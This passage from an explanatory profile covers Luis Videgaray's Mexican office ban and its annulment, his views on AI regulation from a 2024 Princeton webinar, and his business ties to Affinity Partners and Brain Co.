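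Under López Obrador, the same ministry took a much harder line. In June 2019 it opened an inquiry into Videgaray's assets after learning of his possible involvement in the purchase of the fertiliser plant, according to Riviera Maya News' *Former head of Finance and Foreign Relations intends to challenge his 10-year ban*. The ministry concluded that he had been untruthful in his declarations of income and property for 2015, 2016 and 2017, which senior Mexican officials must file each year. On 11 May 2021 it barred him from public office for ten years, the longest ban the law allowed. It announced the ban on 8 June, two days after the midterm elections, and said it had waited because of the campaign.

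The ministry said he had failed to declare bank accounts. Videgaray answered that these were credit cards, that he had mentioned them in an annex to his declarations, and that he had owed nothing on them at the time. The ministry insisted that they were accounts with money in them. Videgaray also said that the ministry's notice acknowledged he had gained no benefit from the alleged omissions. The ministry described the ban as separate from any other investigation, so even if it was right about the accounts, the ban was not a finding that he had taken bribes or profited from the fertiliser plant.

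Videgaray challenged the decision, and in March 2024 a federal appeals court in Mexico City, the Eighteenth Collegiate Court in Administrative Matters of the First Circuit, unanimously annulled the ban. The ban had applied only to public posts in Mexico, so it had never prevented him from working at MIT.

MIT did not do what the graduates asked. *Luis Videgaray Session Overview*, from MIT Seminar XXI, a university programme about national security, lists him as senior lecturer at Sloan and director of the AIPW. The page is undated, but the site gives the programme's dates for 2026–2027, so he probably still holds both posts. The page does not mention the Internet Policy Research Initiative. The World Economic Forum's *Luis Videgaray Caso*, an undated biography, gives the same two MIT titles and adds that he has been a partner in the investment firm Affinity since 2023.

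## What does he argue about AI policy, and what is his stake in the AI business?

Videgaray gave his fullest public account of AI policy on 25 April 2024, in the hour-long Princeton webinar where he also recalled the UN initiative. The economist Markus Brunnermeier, who hosts the series, interviewed him. Videgaray began with his conclusion that nobody really knows how to regulate AI. Still, he thought governments should mostly judge what AI does to people, not how companies build it, and that small countries should press suppliers for guarantees before trying to own data and computing power.

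### Tools and camps

Videgaray says governments can shape AI in three ways. They can spend money on research, education, power for data centres or subsidies for chip makers. They can adopt AI themselves, and because governments are so large, their choices affect how the technology develops. They can also pass laws and sign treaties.

At least 50 countries had national AI strategies by 2024, starting with Canada in 2017. Videgaray thought the strategies had hardly affected regulation but had changed public spending and government use of AI in the countries that took them seriously. Governments and other bodies had also issued more than 100 sets of AI principles, and he suggested reading the word "principles" as "desires". People writing non-binding principles can call for privacy, fairness and transparency all at once, but lawmakers have to decide what happens when these goals conflict. For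 example, differential privacy adds random noise to data or calculations so that nobody can identify an individual, but it can also make a system more biased because the noise distorts results for small groups more than for large ones.

He sorted the debate into four camps. The ethics camp deals with harms that already exist, such as bias, manipulation and decisions nobody can explain. The safety camp worries about future systems that act on their own, copy themselves or improve themselves, and perhaps threaten human existence. Economists study jobs, inequality, market concentration and financial stability, and the geopolitical camp studies rivalry between states. Brunnermeier had asked his audience, who he thought were mostly economists, which of the four should come first in regulation. Ethics got 52 percent, safety 32, economics 10 and geopolitics 6.

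Some people in the ethics camp call AI safety a distraction, sometimes a deliberate one. Videgaray thought they had reason to, but he also said that recent progress had made the safety camp's concerns more relevant. He had sounded more alarmed in his 2018 speech at the UN, where he called AI an existential challenge.

### Makers and takers

Videgaray drew attention to the divide between the few countries that make AI and the many that use what others make, whereas the geopolitical debate is mostly about the United States and China. The divide follows from how companies build AI. Some develop a foundation model, a large general-purpose system that he also calls the base layer, and other firms adapt it for, say, a bank or a hospital. A foundation model costs a great deal to develop no matter how few people use it, so only very large companies and probably governments can afford one. In 2024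 he expected each next-generation model to cost over a billion dollars, and universities were already struggling to take part.

By this measure, even large economies can be takers. "For AI purposes, most countries are small," he told Brunnermeier. He thought most would gain from global rules but doubted they would get them soon. His example was the Geneva talks on lethal autonomous weapons, which were supposed to produce a result by the end of 2019 and still had not. The Council of Europe opened a binding AI convention for signature in September 2024, five months after the webinar, but countries have a lot of freedom in how they apply it.

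### The refused loan

A government that wants binding rules has to choose between one horizontal law for all sectors and separate vertical rules for each. Videgaray thought that horizontal laws attract political attention more easily but that vertical rules probably have more practical merit because so much depends on context. The government also has to decide whether existing regulators or a new one should enforce the rules.

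Some of his remarks about particular countries soon went out of date. He said South Korea, India and Israel had no intention of regulating AI, but South Korea's parliament passed a general AI law eight months later, and it took effect in January 2026. He also said the European Union's AI Act was two years from taking effect, but its first bans applied from February 2025. The rules for high-risk systems were due in August 2026, though the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay them.

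He was right that the United States was unlikely to pass a federal AI law any time soon. Members of Congress have proposed several bills, but Congress has passed no general AI law. In October 2026 President Trump named the leaders of a new federal AI body. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that the body has no statutory authority.

Videgaray saw the choice between regulating inputs and regulating outcomes as critical. If a bank uses AI to decide on loans, a government that regulates inputs would set standards for the system's data, expecting clean and representative data to produce fair decisions. One that regulates outcomes would examine whether the bank had discriminated against a customer it turned down, whatever software it used.

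He preferred the second approach and credited it to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which was applying laws older than AI. Under those laws, an applicant refused by a bank has the right to know why, and the bank cannot simply cite its algorithm's decision. If its system cannot provide reasons, the bank has to change it or stop using it, even though no rule mentions the system. Videgaray's main argument was that AI changes too fast for a law to specify its inputs. He added that even the makers of large models do not fully understand them, which makes it very hard to regulate their inner workings.

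He presented Europe as the example of input regulation, which is only partly fair. The AI Act does set requirements for training data, but it also bans some uses of AI and applies stricter rules to sensitive ones. He did not discuss the American approach's dependence on an agency willing to enforce the old laws. In 2025 the Trump administration tried to dismiss most of the bureau's staff.

### Scissors and irreversible harm

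Videgaray also compared AI to scissors. Cooks, tailors and surgeons use them, and people can injure or kill with them, yet no country has a scissors law. Instead, laws against murder and rules on medical liability apply whatever tool someone used. He thought governments should treat other general-purpose technologies the same way, because nobody can list all their future uses in advance.

Brunnermeier objected that he knew what scissors could do but did not even know the possibilities of AI. Videgaray agreed, saying he had meant only to illustrate what a general-purpose technology is, and that AI is much more than that.

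He conceded more than he needed to in this comparison. Laws written for familiar harms may miss new ones, but the same objection applies at least as strongly to input rules, because a government that cannot foresee how people will use a system also cannot say which training data would make it safe.

Irreversible harm is a harder problem for him. A bank can reconsider a loan and compensate the customer, but if an AI system helped cause a catastrophe, a court could not restore what people had lost, and the company responsible might not be able to pay. Brunnermeier had come close to this point in his opening remarks, when he warned that if innovation outpaces society's ability to adapt, the damage could reinforce itself and pass a tipping point. One remedy he listed was to hold a product back until regulators know more about its effects, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with medicines.

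Videgaray did not address the tipping point. His approach suits the ethics camp much better than the safety camp, because regulators can see and often correct the harms that worry the ethics camp. Governments could partly address the safety camp's concerns by testing how systems behave before their release. Such tests judge behaviour, as he wants, without waiting for someone to get hurt, but they find only the dangers that testers think to look for.

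### Advice to smaller countries

Videgaray used Costa Rica to show why takers have trouble regulating AI. A Costa Rican developer might build a product on an American model, with data from Europe and tools from Asia, and the model would run on computers abroad. Costa Rica's government has authority over the developer but little over the rest of this supply chain.

Many emerging countries want to solve the problem by keeping data at home and owning computing power. Videgaray doubted that this was efficient, because large suppliers have such a cost advantage. He would first ask what guarantees companies like OpenAI and Anthropic give to developers and the public in a country such as Lesotho, and who is liable when a product fails. He did not recommend that small Caribbean islands write their own AI laws, but he thought they should still study the suppliers' terms of service, work out how to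 enforce them, and decide how to protect local consumers and developers.

He had explained the liability problem in more detail in an interview, apparently from 2023, on Harvard's Data-Smart City Pod. A city might hire a startup to fine-tune a foundation model, which means training it a little further on the city's own data. If the result goes wrong, it may be unclear whether the startup or the model's maker is responsible. The startup is a customer bound by the maker's terms and can do little to repair the model. He therefore told cities to treat procurement as their key task. He said they should have a plan before they buy and keep data scientists on staff, even though they will not build models themselves.

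This advice assumes that the buyer can get better terms. Costa Rica can hold the local developer liable, but the developer often cannot fix the fault. The foreign company that can fix it would lose little by refusing a small country's demands. Above Videgaray's biography on its page *A good AI program must start with good data*, MIT Sloan advises moving away from vendors who will not adapt their terms, which works if another supplier offers something better. Small countries might do better by negotiating as a group or by copying terms that larger buyers have already won, but in the webinar Videgaray did not say how they should go about it.

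The case for sovereign AI, meaning models and computing power under a country's own control, is strongest where bargaining with foreign suppliers fails. Those suppliers can raise their prices, change their terms or leave. Videgaray also acknowledged that the big models are trained mostly on English text and reflect Western culture more than others, though he thought local developers could correct much of this.

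Rich small states such as Qatar can afford to try. Its sovereign wealth fund tripled its programme for venture capital funds to 3 billion dollars and added subsidised AI computing to attract startups (Sergie, 2026, *Qatar offers AI compute to lure startups*). The country has also set up a national AI company, Qai (PYMNTS, *Qatar Launches National AI Firm as Gulf Tech Investments Ramp Up*).

Mexico has found it harder. *Mexico 2025 generous AI promises few finished products*, an opinion article in Mexico Business News, listed what the government had announced by December 2025. A national AI laboratory had missed its October deadline. The economy minister had presented a Mexican language model without code, documentation or test results, and a planned supercomputer did not yet exist. These delays support Videgaray's doubt that most countries should start there, although one year of delays does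 not prove that the plans will fail.

His advice also assumed that very large closed models would stay ahead of open ones, though he called this an open question. At the end of 2026 the strongest models are still closed, but the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only some months behind. A country can therefore run a capable model on its own computers without paying to train one, which makes sovereignty much cheaper than he suggested. It would still need hardware and skilled staff, and it would probably have no supplier bound by a guarantee.

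### Affinity Partners

Videgaray had a business interest in AI when he gave this advice. He had been a partner since 2023 at Affinity Partners, the investment firm of his old White House contact Jared Kushner, and he leads its AI practice, according to his World Economic Forum biography.

Kushner formed Affinity in 2021 and raised most of its first fund from Middle Eastern state investors, the largest being Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund. Axios reported in 2026, in *Jared Kushner's new fund raises old questions*, that the firm had begun talks with the Saudis about investing in a second fund. By then Kushner was also Trump's unpaid envoy on Gaza, Ukraine and Iran, so he was seeking money from governments with a direct interest in his diplomacy. He reportedly dismisses the idea of a conflict. The criticism is of Kushner, not Videgaray, but it affects the firm whose AI work Videgaray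 leads.

### Brain Co.

Affinity also backs Brain Co., a San Francisco company that builds AI applications for governments and large firms. It came out of a February 2024 meeting between Kushner and Elad Gil, a Silicon Valley investor. Ynet, in *Jared Kushner launches AI startup with top Israeli tech entrepreneur*, reported that Videgaray also took part. The company worked in secret until September 2025, when it announced $30 million in funding led by Affinity and Gil's firm.

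Videgaray is most accurately described as a board member who helped start Brain Co., though press reports such as Calcalist's call him a co-founder. The company's announcement, *Brain Co launches from stealth with 30 million Series A* (2025), says the firm was "incubated by" Gil, Kushner, Videgaray and Eric Wu, its chairman. Wu's launch text, printed in Sourcery's *Elad Gil, Jared Kushner & Eric Wu on AI in the Enterprise*, names Wu and three others as co-founders and says Videgaray "joined as a board member". A Brain Co. job advertisement, *AI Deployment Lead* (2026), names only Gil and Kushner as founders.

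When Brunnermeier asked in the Princeton webinar whether AI could reduce bureaucracy, Videgaray said he was very optimistic and cited construction permits, a case he said he was "close to". He thought AI could make permits faster, more transparent and less vulnerable to corruption. The webinar took place two months after the meeting that led to Brain Co., and the company listed construction permits first when it described its work in 2025. But Videgaray did not name the case, and Brain Co.'s launch statements do not mention it, so the connection is only a possibility. Brunnermeier had introduced him by his MIT work and his two ministerial posts, and neither man mentioned Affinity.

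Brain Co.'s best-known product is a building permit system that Qatar's Ministry of Municipality launched in October 2025. It reads engineering drawings, checks them against the building rules and shows engineers what to correct. Qatar's Government Communications Office said in *Prime Minister attends launch of AI-Powered Building Permits System* that the system cut the time for a permit from 30 days to 120 minutes. Doha News reported that, at the launch, a ministry official said the process used to take months, while Brain Co.'s chief executive said it took up to 50 days. The ministry also said AI handled up to 70 percent of the processes in the first phase without human intervention.

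All these figures come from the buyer and the seller, and they measure speed, not whether the system catches as many dangerous mistakes as human reviewers did. That matters because governments check building plans in advance so that they do not have to rely on lawsuits after a collapse. The application Videgaray praised is therefore a good example of regulation meant to prevent harm.

The company has kept expanding in the Gulf. In February Brain Co. (2026) announced plans for a flagship office in Doha. Saleem (2026) reported in *From Silicon Valley to Doha* that its new chief executive, Dan Ashton, appeared on stage there with an Affinity director and described further work in healthcare, insurance and government services. On 27 September Qatar's investment promotion agency agreed to introduce Brain Co. to public and private bodies and to develop pilot projects with it, according to a Qatar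 News Agency notice on Simplify's *Brain Co* page. Four days later the company announced a contract with Knighthead Life, an American annuity insurer.

Some of Videgaray's advice suits Brain Co. The company builds on other firms' models, so it benefits when those firms accept more liability, and it also benefits when governments adopt AI. But outcome rules would make Brain Co. or its customers responsible for bad decisions, and a government with its own data scientists would be a more demanding client. He was already discussing supply chains and liability in the Harvard interview, apparently before Brain Co. existed, so the investment doesn't necessarily explain his views. Officials who ask him how to buy AI should still know that he sits on the board of a company that sells it.
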